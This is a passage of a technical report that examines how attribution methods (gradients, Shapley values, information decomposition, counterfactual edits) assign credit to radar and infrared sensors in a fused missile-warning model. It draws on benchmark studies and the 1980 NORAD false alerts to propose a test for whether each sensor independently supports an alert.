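| +9 and +1 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| +9 and +9 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

Radar support is by far the strongest in the last alert, but radar's attribution there is close to zero. Converting the attributions into shares cancels the slope, but the first and last alerts are then both split 50/50 between radar and infrared.

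Scoring log-odds, as Hasić and colleagues do, removes this problem, because the slope of an additive model is then always 1 and the attributions are the two terms. Using log-odds doesn't help if the network levels off internally. A model that outputs 3.0 whenever at least one sensor shows a clear missile has a slope of zero when both do, so neither sensor gets any credit. If a model outputs the larger of two terms, infrared at 9.0 would get all the credit and radar at 8.9 none.

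The method also assigns zero attribution to any input of zero. If developers encode an empty radar scan as zeros, the scan gets no attribution even when it is strong evidence against an attack. The method still has a reference input, because multiplying by the input makes zero the reference. Its results on real networks are also erratic. In tests by Hasić and colleagues, it identified the right modality 94 percent of the time for a model that relied on images and 12 percent of the time for one that relied on text.

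*Integrated gradients* avoids the saturation problem by adding up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one, including the steep part in the middle. With a reference of zero for both terms, it gives each sensor 49.9 percentage points in the +9 and +9 alert. But it gives each sensor nearly as much, 47.5 points, in the +4.5 and +4.5 alert, where neither could cross the threshold alone.

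### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, measures how much information two sources provide about an outcome and how much of that information they share. It uses *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a fair coin toss.

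Let *Y* be the outcome, such as attack or no attack, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the infrared and radar data. The method splits the information into four parts, none of them negative. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are unique to one source, Red is redundant (available from either source) and Syn is synergistic (available only from both together):

MI(*Y*; *X*₁, *X*₂) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + Red + Syn

MI(*Y*; *X*₁) = *U*₁ + Red

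MI(*Y*; *X*₂) = *U*₂ + Red

Ma and Yu (2025) point out in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* that these three equations have four unknowns, so they usually have infinitely many solutions. Solving them requires a separate definition of one of the parts, and there are several competing definitions of redundancy. The equations do determine the difference Syn − Red, which has the same form as the interaction term in the Shapley–Taylor method. The decomposition adds separate estimates of Syn and Red, which distinguish a model with a lot of both from a model with neither.

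If each sensor independently has an even chance of detecting something, then under the rule that requires both sensors, the two together provide 0.81 bits about the alert and each alone provides 0.31. These figures allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits, with synergy always 0.19 bits higher than redundancy. Under a common definition, which Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2014, synergy is the information the two sources actually provide together minus the least they could provide under any joint distribution that preserves each source's own relationship with the outcome. Here that definition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, 0.50 of synergy and nothing unique to either sensor.

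The either-sufficient rule gives the same numbers as the both-required rule, because swapping "detection" with "no detection" and "alert" with "no alert" turns one rule into the other, and mutual information does not depend on labels. In this example, then, the decomposition does not distinguish an alert that each sensor could justify alone from one that needs both, which is the distinction a crew cares about most. The decomposition averages over quiet hours as well as alerts, and the sensors are as redundant about quiet hours under the both-required rule as they are about alerts under the either-sufficient rule.

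### Two methods from late 2025

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, November 2025) applies the decomposition to the internal features of models that process images and text. The method clusters a trained model's text, image and output features separately. An iterative algorithm then estimates the four parts from how often the clusters occur together. The method needs access to the model's internals, but it doesn't require retraining the model or removing inputs.

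Each modality's share is its unique information divided by the total unique information, *U*₁/(*U*₁ + *U*₂). The formula leaves out redundancy and synergy, although it was meant to account for interactions. This is a serious flaw for dual phenomenology, whose purpose is redundancy. If both sensors have the same relationship with the output, the Bertschinger definition makes both unique parts zero, and the share is zero divided by zero. Amit and colleagues report shares of about 50 percent on artificial data in which the output was the sum or product of two identically distributed inputs. The exact unique parts are zero there too, so the even split probably reflects estimation errors of similar small size.

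Their own test with meaningless text is also discouraging. Replacing the text with filler ("Lorem Ipsum") lowered its share only from 57.4 to 52.3 percent, and scrambling the word order raised it to 61.2 percent. The shares also depended on how the model mixed its inputs. The image's share was 55.3 percent when cross-attention ran from image to text and 38.5 percent when it ran the other way. That could reflect a real difference in how the models used images, or features that no longer match their labels.

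Ma and Yu's version, published in December 2025, builds the decomposition into the training of a model that predicts a number. The training pushes the features of the two modalities and the target toward a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, for which the four parts are much easier to calculate. The model then adds the first modality's features, the second's and their product, with weights based on *U*₁, *U*₂ and Syn.

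Redundancy belongs to neither modality, so during training a virtual coin toss assigns all of it to one or the other. The toss can largely determine the weights. On a task of locating CT scan slices along the body from measurements of bone and air, the unique parts were 0.045 and 0.067, redundancy was 1.675 and synergy was 1.147. The weight on bone would be 59 percent or 2 percent, depending on the toss. For two sensors that confirm each other, such a weight would be close to meaningless, but the redundancy figure would be useful.

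Ma and Yu checked their results by testing with single modalities. For a robot inserting a peg, the decomposition found a lot of unique information in vision and none in touch. As this implied, the squared error was 1.53 × 10⁻⁴ with both, 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ with vision alone and 93.5 × 10⁻⁴ with touch alone. In a brain-age task, the decomposition found no unique information in functional MRI scans, and the average error rose from 6.3 years with both kinds of scan to 10.3 years with functional scans alone.

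A third check is less convincing. On a set of video clips rated for sentiment, Ma and Yu's method found mostly redundancy between text and audio, while an earlier method found mostly synergy. Ma and Yu then trained single-modality predictors. Accuracy over seven sentiment levels was 29.6 percent with text alone and 32.0 percent with audio added, and they took the small gain as support for redundancy. But adding a useless input could also produce a small gain, and the audio-only and video-only predictors classified sentiment as positive or negative with only 52 to 54 percent accuracy. By the equations above, redundancy cannot exceed the information the weaker source provides alone, so their redundancy estimate of 9.15 would require audio to predict sentiment almost perfectly. They trained on batches of 32 cases with 64 features per modality, which is probably too few cases to estimate these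 quantities, so the single-modality results are more trustworthy than the decomposition.

### Data, model or decision

These methods describe different things, and only some of them apply to a single alert.

| Figure | What it describes | Specific to one alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate or attention weight | One intermediate step in the model | Yes, unless the weight is a learned constant |
| Gradient-times-input | The model's response to small changes in this input | Yes |
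| Decomposition of sensor data and true outcomes | The data | No |
| Amit and colleagues' shares | The statistical link between a model's internal features and its output | Yes, they report shares for single cases as well as for whole datasets |
| Ma and Yu's four parts | The link between learned features and the true outcome | No |

Ma and Yu list explanations of single cases as future work. Even for a whole dataset, redundancy between sensors does not show that a model used both. Suppose half of a developer's simulations are attacks, and every attack produces both a plume and a radar track while the rest produce neither. Each sensor then provides the same one bit of information, which fully determines whether there is an attack, so a model could ignore radar and still be right every time.

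Replacing the true outcome with the model's output does not distinguish an infrared-only model from one that uses both sensors. Because radar and infrared always agree, the radar data would predict the infrared-only model's output perfectly, and the decomposition would again be one bit of pure redundancy for both models. The two models behave differently only when the sensors disagree, so the developer would have to supply such cases, for instance by pairing a plume with an empty radar scan and rerunning the model.

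## How the estimates score when the right answer is known

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody knows how much each input contributed to a typical network's output. One way to test them is to build a model that has to depend on a particular input and see whether each method identifies that input. Hasić and colleagues did this in August 2026 with eight methods, including their own counterfactual method.

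### Identifying the one input that matters

Each example paired a picture of a colored handwritten digit with a text record containing a number. The two were chosen independently, so neither gave any clue to the other. One classifier had to report the digit in the picture, and another had to report the number in the text. Both consisted of Google's Gemma 3 language model with a small trained network on top. The image classifier was right in 95.4 percent of test cases and the text classifier in all of them. A classifier that relied on the wrong input could only have guessed, so each one almost certainly used the right input.

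Seven of the eight methods then divided the credit for each of 100 inputs per classifier. A *hit* means the method gave the most credit to the right modality. A method that always chose the image would score 100 percent on one classifier and 0 percent on the other, for an average of 50 percent.

| Method | Hits, image classifier | Hits, text classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
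| Counterfactual method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 80.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 78.7% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 69.9% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 62.5% |
| Gradient-times-input | 94.3% | 12.0% | 53.2% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for small parts of the input, using a sample of altered inputs. EAGLE searches for parts that are sufficient or necessary for the answer. MultiViz analyzes how important each modality is and how the modalities interact.

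Several methods favored one modality whatever the classifier did. Gradient-times-input gave the image 84 percent of the credit with the image classifier and 77 percent with the text classifier, so its average is barely better than always choosing the image. MM-SHAP leaned toward text. If an output is equally likely to come from either classifier and MM-SHAP gives text the larger share, these hit rates imply that text is the right answer only 57 percent of the time.

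KernelSHAP's mistakes would be easy to miss. For the text classifier, it gave on average 52 percent of the credit to the image and 48 percent to the text. A crew that saw such a split between radar and infrared would probably conclude that both sensors had contributed about equally, even though one had contributed almost nothing.

The two methods with perfect scores treat each modality as one player, whereas MM-SHAP, KernelSHAP and gradient-times-input add up credit from many small pieces. This favors analyzing whole sensors, but it isn't conclusive because the methods also differ in their reference inputs. The task was also easy for any whole-modality method. The text had no bearing on the image classifier's answer, so replacing it should hardly have changed the output, and plain ablation would probably have scored close to 100 percent too.

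Even so, one whole-modality method, SHAPE, did poorly on the image classifier. SHAPE has no hit rate because it scores a whole dataset at once. It gave text 91.6 percent of the credit for the text classifier, but for the image classifier, which needed only the picture, it gave the image only 10 percent and the interaction 87.8 percent. This may be because the image classifier failed when its text input was missing, since its training had never included such an input.

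### Searching for edits that change the answer

The counterfactual method gets its reference inputs from two *diffusion models*, one for images and one for text. A diffusion model is a generator that learns to restore data from noise. The image model adds noise to all of the original image or to a small window of it, then restores it, which gives a similar image with some details changed. The text model replaces lines of the record with others that would be plausible there.

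The search keeps several candidate edits at once. It repeatedly checks how far each one lowers the probability of the original answer, then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. A candidate passes if it changes the classifier's answer and the new answer stays the same through several more rounds of adding noise to the picture and restoring it. The method keeps the passing candidates closest to the original as references. It then runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited inputs, averages the log-odds over the references, and calculates the signed Shapley–Taylor terms. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

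The edits also show which details affected the result. In one case, a classifier given a chest X-ray and its accompanying report diagnosed a collapsed lung, although the report ruled it out. The method attributed 86.8 percent of the diagnosis to the image, and the edit that changed the diagnosis removed a tube from the X-ray. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the tube with the condition. Similarly, an edit that removes a patch of sun glare might cancel a missile alert.

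Hasić and colleagues tested this use by planting shortcuts in the training data. In 2 percent of the digit examples, a small marker in the corner of the picture indicated a zero. In another 2 percent, a "Site:" line in the text indicated the answer. In 6 percent of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, a hospital's initials on the image indicated an abnormal result. They tested on cases where the classifier followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence.

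To detect shortcuts, the method compares each case's three signed terms with those of a reference population (200 digit examples or 100 X-ray studies). It flags cases that are unusual enough to meet the review threshold.

| Type of case | Flagged at threshold 0.05 | At 0.10 | At 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, image shortcut | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
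| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| X-rays, image shortcut | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The method missed about a quarter of the text shortcuts at the middle threshold and still missed a fifth at the loosest. These misses could not be seen in the average attribution. The text shortcut raised the text's average share from 41 to 73 percent, almost as large a shift as the image marker produced in the image's share.

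The samples were also very small. Hasić and colleagues used at most 15 digit examples or 10 X-ray studies per group and ran them with three random seeds. With no false alarms in 15 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

InterSHAP detected shortcuts almost as well as the counterfactual method. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, InterSHAP scored 0.985 for digits and 1.000 for X-rays at separating shortcut cases from normal ones, while the counterfactual method scored 0.987 and 1.000. MM-SHAP scored 0.438 and 0.360, worse than chance. The counterfactual method's generated edits also locate the shortcut. They overlapped with the planted image markers by 97 percent for digits and 84 percent for X-rays, compared with 56 and 15 percent for the best competing methods.

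This takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, which is easily fast enough for an investigation after a false alarm. During an alert, four runs of the model would take much less time and let a crew notice an unusual case nearly as well.

Flagging unusual cases can miss a common shortcut because, as Hasić and colleagues acknowledge, the shortcut can look typical. This weakness matters more for missile warning than for X-rays. If a warning model had not used radar in any simulated attack, a real alert based entirely on infrared would look normal.

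### Two inputs that are each enough

In the hit-rate test, one modality always dominated. Hasić and colleagues also trained a third classifier that needed both inputs, because it had to report both the digit and the number. They used it only to study how attribution changes as an input degrades, not to score the methods against a known answer. They didn't test a model for which either input alone was enough, which is the strongest form of confirmation under dual phenomenology.

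InterSHAP scored 100 percent, yet it drops the sign of the interaction and can give identical shares to an alert that either sensor could justify alone and one that requires both. A perfect hit rate therefore provides little reassurance that a method can tell a crew which kind of alert they have.

Amit and colleagues came closer when they tested their information-based method on artificial data made of ones and zeros. In one dataset, the output was 1 only if both inputs were 1, and in another, it was 1 only if exactly one input was. In two more, the output copied a single input. In the last, both inputs were identical to the output, as when a plume and a radar track always appear together. For this last dataset, their estimates correctly showed maximum redundancy and no synergy.

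This verifies that the method can measure redundancy in simple data, but not that it can detect whether a model used both inputs. For the data where the answer requires both inputs, Amit and colleagues expected each input to provide some unique information, but the exact amount is zero under the definition they adopted.

A better test would use small models written by hand to follow a known rule. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, pairs its artificial data with handcrafted models because many models can fit the same data equally well. Knowing how the data arose therefore does not establish what a trained model does with them. The digit classifiers avoided this problem because the picture and the text were independent. Simulated missile attacks would have this problem if a plume and a track always appeared together.

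Developers could write four such models, one for each toy rule (both inputs required, either sufficient, half from each, infrared only), and check whether a method identifies the rule. The signed Shapley–Taylor terms would be mathematically guaranteed to identify it if the reference inputs were equivalent to no data. For that method, the check would mainly test the reference inputs, which are the part most likely to be wrong.

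### Tests on radar and thermal data

Research on self-driving cars provides the closest test with real radar data. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models that locate vehicles using cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). The method runs the network once, records how strongly each internal unit responds, and freezes those responses. This turns the network into a linear calculation for that one input. The output then splits exactly into a camera part, a radar part and a leftover "bias" part.

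A test of the split replaced the radar data with an unrelated sample and kept the camera data, so the radar part should change and the camera part should stay the same. The new radar part had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original, and the camera part had a correlation of 1.00. In the same test with ordinary Shapley values, the camera's attribution had a correlation of 0.69 with its original. Combining the two methods raised this to 0.94.

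These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the method's design guarantees the perfect correlation. The frozen network comes from the original inputs, and its camera part depends only on camera data, so replacing the radar data cannot change that part. It is also not obviously a fault for one sensor's attribution to change when the other sensor's data change. Suppose either sensor alone is enough for an alert, and an empty scan replaces the radar track. Infrared's Shapley value then rises from 0.5 to 1, as it should, because infrared is now the only support for the alert.

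Park and colleagues found that the leftover part could detect some vehicles by itself, which they attribute partly to interactions between the sensors. A warning crew would have to decide what to do with evidence that belonged to neither radar nor infrared. The test also had no known right answer for how much each sensor contributed to a detection.

The most useful evidence for thermal infrared comes from a test that uses no attribution method. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) studied pedestrian detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. In most training data, pedestrians show up in the thermal image. The test used pedestrians behind windows or heat-insulating cloth, who were visible in the ordinary image but not in the thermal one. The detectors missed these pedestrians because they had learned to treat a missing thermal signal as decisive.

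A fused warning model could learn the same habit if every simulated missile had a bright plume, and might then dismiss a clear radar track whenever the infrared data were blank. Developers could test for this by giving the model a radar track without a plume. They would know what both sensors showed and would only need to look at the model's output. Such deliberate conflicts between the sensors seem like a better way to learn about a model's habits than any attribution share, although they can't explain a particular alert.

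Other work with radar is narrower. *Towards Balanced Multi-Modal Learning in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) calculates Shapley contributions for several sensors, including radar, in a model that estimates body positions. It warns that using prediction error as the score may misrepresent how informative each sensor is. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares ways of altering satellite radar images to explain how models detect floods. It examines which parts of a radar image matter and does not compare radar with another sensor. None of these tests combined radar with infrared in a model whose correct attribution was known.

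### What a Shapley value cannot predict

A good score on one task does not mean that an attribution can answer other questions about the same model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the reference inputs. It is *linear* if each input gets the credit it would get alone whenever the model simply adds up separate effects.

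The theorem concerns how the output would respond if one input changed slightly from its present value. An analyst might, for example, use radar's attribution to predict whether a slightly stronger echo would raise or lower the fused score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. That is, the rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false detections.

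The proof shows that any attribution value is compatible with any model behavior near the actual input. Three invented warning models illustrate this. Each adds an infrared term to a radar term that is 0 with no echo and +4 at the alert's actual echo strength of 10, so radar's Shapley value is +4 in all three when "no echo" is the reference.

| How the radar term depends on echo strength | Effect of a slightly stronger echo |
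|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 0.4 per unit | Raises the score |
| Jumps to +4 at strength 5, then stays there | No effect |
| Rises to +8 at strength 5, then falls back to +4 at strength 10 | Lowers the score |

To see whether the worst-case theorem matters for real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested 20 examples per network. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Even for a very simple family of one-variable formulas, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

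The four-run calculations remain valid despite the theorem. A Shapley value correctly summarizes the outputs *N*, *I*, *R* and *B*, but analysts should not use it to predict outputs they never calculated. A crew that wants to know whether an alert would survive a 10 percent weaker echo should weaken the echo by 10 percent and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach in general, which is to define the question exactly and then query the model directly. To check for separate support, an analyst should compare *I* and *R* with the alert threshold.

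The same result implies that someone could build a model whose attributions give a misleading picture of how it behaves.

### When methods disagree

An analyst who runs several methods on one alert should expect different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) made this problem widely known by comparing six methods on four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, and 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86 percent of responses to an online study, practitioners either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as finding median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

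Sarpong and Commey later explained much of the disagreement by pointing out that methods often calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while a Shapley value describes the effect of replacing the input. They argue that a disagreement is evidence about the methods only if both use the same output, the same reference inputs and the same way of altering the data. An analyst should check that these match before deciding that either method is faulty. However, a method that gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings is unstable.

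*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods to how they handle interactions and dependence between inputs. It divides the data into regions where these have less influence and explains each region separately. For missile warning, a natural division would be between alerts issued before a radar could have detected the missile and alerts issued after, since an average radar attribution across both groups would describe neither group.

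Agreement between methods can mislead too. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and ordinary Shapley values can all give a 50/50 split when neither sensor could justify the alert alone, so matching splits are not strong evidence that both sensors confirmed it. The methods share this limitation, which makes their agreement like that of two infrared satellites responding to the same ground fire.

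### What an interval around a Shapley value covers

The meaning of an interval around a sensor's contribution depends on what was varied to produce it. Reporting the radar contribution as "2.1, with a 90 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.8" makes it look more trustworthy than reporting 2.1 alone. With two whole sensors and one fixed reference, however, the Shapley values are exact, so they have no sampling error for an interval to describe.

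*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* addresses a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much a modality's Shapley value varies among similar inputs. The method randomly splits cases with known outcomes into two halves and uses one half to train a separate predictor for every combination of modalities. For each case in the other half, called the *calibration* cases, it measures how much each modality reduced the prediction error and calculates the modality's Shapley value from these reductions. For a new case, it reports the estimated range in which each modality's value tends to fall for similar inputs.

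The interval therefore covers how much a modality's improvement to prediction varies between similar cases. The improvement is uncertain for a new case because calculating it requires the true outcome. A 90 percent interval should contain the new case's value about 90 percent of the time, apart from a correction for the smoothing in the estimate.

For a missile alert, the interval would omit most of what a crew wants to know. It describes predictors trained for each combination of sensors, not the deployed fused model. A positive value means that radar made the prediction more accurate, not that it pushed the score toward "attack". The calculation also fixes the training data and the baseline, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change if either were different.

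The guarantee also requires calibration cases that resemble the new one. The method allows some kinds of input to be more common in use than in calibration, provided the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In missile warning, the calibration cases would be simulated attacks, and they would have to meet that condition. If the simulated radar tracks were cleaner than real ones, the interval could be narrow and miss the correct value.

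The paper's experiments show how much a modality's value can vary between groups. The paper tested whether three kinds of brain measurement helped to predict memory and thinking in 557 people. Scans of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, made a statistically significant contribution for women (p = 0.014) but not for men (p = 1.00). A radar's value could likewise differ between ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, and a single interval for all attacks would hide the difference.

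### Retraining can change which sensor matters

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models whose predictions agree can still have different attributions, depending on the type of model. This could happen whenever developers update a warning system, since the new version may pass every accuracy test while using its sensors differently.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (July 2026) measured such changes in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*. They trained models on a series of tasks involving pictures, questions, charts and text that software had read from images. After each stage, they returned to the earlier tasks and removed one kind of input at a time to see how much the output changed. They called it *hidden forgetting* when accuracy on an earlier task stayed nearly the same but the model's reliance on the inputs shifted by more than a set amount.

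A common safeguard is to train the updated model to reproduce the old model's outputs. This reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 3.41 to 1.82 percent. But 64.7 percent of the comparisons with little loss of accuracy showed hidden forgetting. The most influential input changed for 35.9 percent of the questions that the model answered correctly both before and after the update.

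Some of those changes may be smaller than they sound. If two inputs matter about equally, a slight shift can swap their order. When either input alone is enough, removing one at a time has almost no effect, so the ranking is mostly noise. The results also come from inputs other than radar and infrared. Still, they show that stable accuracy is poor evidence that reliance on each input is stable.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty during training whenever the updated model relied on its inputs differently from the old model. Hidden forgetting fell to 10.8 percent of comparisons, and changes in the most influential input fell to 14.6 percent. Training took about 56 percent more computing resources, but using the model took no more than before. The penalty also preserves flaws in how the old model used its inputs. If the old warning model did not use radar, this training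 would push the new one away from using it too.

An audit of how a fused model uses its sensors therefore goes out of date when developers update the model. Missile-warning models would need updates whenever the sensors changed, as they did when the Space Force retired the last Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. Developers could keep a fixed set of simulated alerts, including some in which the sensors conflict, and compare *N*, *I*, *R* and *B* for each before and after every update. A fall in *R* on clear radar tracks would show that the new version was worse at recognizing an attack from radar alone, even if every fused score still crossed the threshold.

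## Separate sensor readouts and a test for support from both

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice made American command posts display Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Crews rejected the displays within minutes, partly because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The crews did not need to know how the computers had produced the displayed numbers. A crew using a fused model could make a similar check if it could see each sensor's evidence separately from the fused score.

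### The false alerts of June 3 and 6, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the count had jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes into the incident, the National Military Command Center's display also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterward it showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already hit their targets.

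The numbers came from equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent such messages constantly to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explain that the chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s, and that different command posts received different errors. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false attack.

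Air Force personnel said they rejected the displays because the sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real launch would produce, and the command posts were getting very different numbers. Brown's memorandum adds that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer outputs, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. A fact sheet that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later reported that NORAD's data showed all the sensors working properly, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack.

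The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On June 6, NORAD reproduced the error while trying to find its cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, describes a similar rule, under which SAC would wait for a NORAD report of medium or high confidence or for direct sensor data. Either was enough, so the rule protected against a corrupted message but did not require two kinds of sensor.

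An attribution method applied to NORAD's analysis computers would have explained their correct output of "no attack" but would not have revealed the error, which entered later. Comparing the sensor data with the final display can catch a fault anywhere between the two.

However, the comparison was incomplete for ICBMs. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors, including the radars that would first detect ICBMs, reported only to NORAD. SAC could therefore check both kinds of sensor itself for a submarine attack, but depended on NORAD for most of the radar evidence of an ICBM attack.

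### Detectors that see only one sensor

Crews could not read raw radar and infrared data fast enough during an alert, so the modern equivalent of the 1980 check is a *standalone detector*, a separate model or processing chain that receives only one sensor's data and runs alongside the fused model. The *sensor-alone outputs*, *I* and *R*, come from the fused model itself.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues show how often two standalone detectors for self-driving cars agree. They argue that no one can check in advance from a fused detector's learned weights which sensor it will rely on where. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same driving scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. The last column of the table is calculated from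 the others.

| Distance from the car | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | Share of detected objects that both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 55% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 75% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 58% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 47% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 46% |

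A car that reacted only to objects both detectors found would ignore 45 percent of the objects that at least one of them found. Beyond 30 meters, where detections would give a driver the earliest warning, it would ignore more than half.

The two detectors also tended to miss the same objects. The camera detector found 46.4 percent of all objects and the LiDAR detector 60.2 percent. If their misses were unrelated, 21 percent of objects would have gone undetected by either, but the actual figure was 31 percent. Distance does not fully explain this, because the actual figure exceeded the expected one in every distance band. Beyond 50 meters, for instance, it was 58 percent rather than 48 percent. Some objects are probably small or hidden enough to be hard for any sensor to detect. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives another example: radar and lidar software can both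 fail to separate a stationary object from its background.

The share of objects that only the camera found also varied by type, and was 16.8 percent for traffic cones and 2.9 percent for trucks. Similarly, the types of missile with bright plumes need not be the ones with strong radar echoes, so a single agreement rate for all attacks would be misleading.

The percentages depend on the choice of detectors. With a weaker camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found fell from 13.7 to 6.4 percent. Cao and colleagues also counted missed objects but not false detections, so they have no data on how often both detectors report an object that isn't there. This is a more serious limitation for missile warning, because dual phenomenology exists mainly to prevent false alarms.

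Cao and colleagues also used their results to map how reliable each sensor is at each location around the car. Engineers can inspect the map before anyone uses it. A similar map for a warning radar could give the chance of detecting a missile at a predicted position, which STRATCOM's coverage ratings do not show.

### Three alarms with similar attributions

The next table gives the fused model's outputs for three invented alarms in log-odds, with probabilities in parentheses. The alert threshold is 0, or 50 percent, so the model reports an attack in all three cases.

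| Alarm | Neither | Infrared alone | Radar alone | Both | Shapley shares (infrared/radar) | Separate support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 (0.2%) | +2 (88%) | +1.5 (82%) | +7 (99.9%) | 52/48 | yes |
| B | −6 (0.2%) | +3 (95%) | −5 (0.7%) | +3.4 (97%) | 93/7 | no |
| C | −6 (0.2%) | −1 (27%) | −1.5 (18%) | +3 (95%) | 53/47 | no |

Alarms A and C have almost the same Shapley shares. In A, the Shapley values are 6.75 for infrared and 6.25 for radar. In C, they are 4.75 and 4.25. But either sensor alone would have triggered A, while C required both.

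The interaction term is −2.5 in A, −0.6 in B and −0.5 in C. It is negative even in C, where neither sensor's evidence is sufficient, so a negative value does not show that either sensor would have been enough alone.

In alarm B, radar's Shapley value is +0.7, but radar alone raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.7 percent, so the alarm depends almost entirely on infrared. Radar's small share is a useful sign of this here, but a small share does not always mean weak support. If infrared added 30 to the log-odds and radar added 6.5, radar's share would be only 18 percent, but radar alone would still cross the threshold.

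The result also depends on the threshold. At the 90 percent threshold used in earlier examples, neither sensor would support alarm A on its own, because their separate scores are 88 and 82 percent. The fused score would still be 99.9 percent. Developers therefore have to decide whether each sensor should meet the same threshold as the fused score or a lower one.

### The test

A test for separate support can combine the sensor-alone outputs with the kind of check that crews made in 1980. An alert passes if it meets three conditions:

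1. Both sensors supplied measured data on the event, and each could have detected a missile at the predicted position.
2. The fused model's output is above the alert threshold with infrared data alone, and also with radar data alone.
3. A standalone infrared detector and a standalone radar detector each report a missile, and the two reports match in time, position and direction.

The first condition distinguishes a lack of radar detections that is evidence against an attack from one caused by an outage or a missile not yet in view. In the first minutes after an ICBM launch, the test should return "too early", and displaying "failed" would be misleading.

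The second condition is about the fused model, and its result depends on the reference input. A learned absent marker is the best choice for that input. The third condition is about the sensor data and does not depend on the fused model.

An alert can meet one condition but not the other. If the standalone radar detector reports a clear track but *R* is low, the fused model has probably not learned to recognize an attack from radar. The attack may be real and well confirmed, but the fused score does not reflect that confirmation. If *R* is high but the standalone detector reports nothing, the model may be responding to an unrealistic combination of radar data and reference input. The crew should then be suspicious of the fused score.

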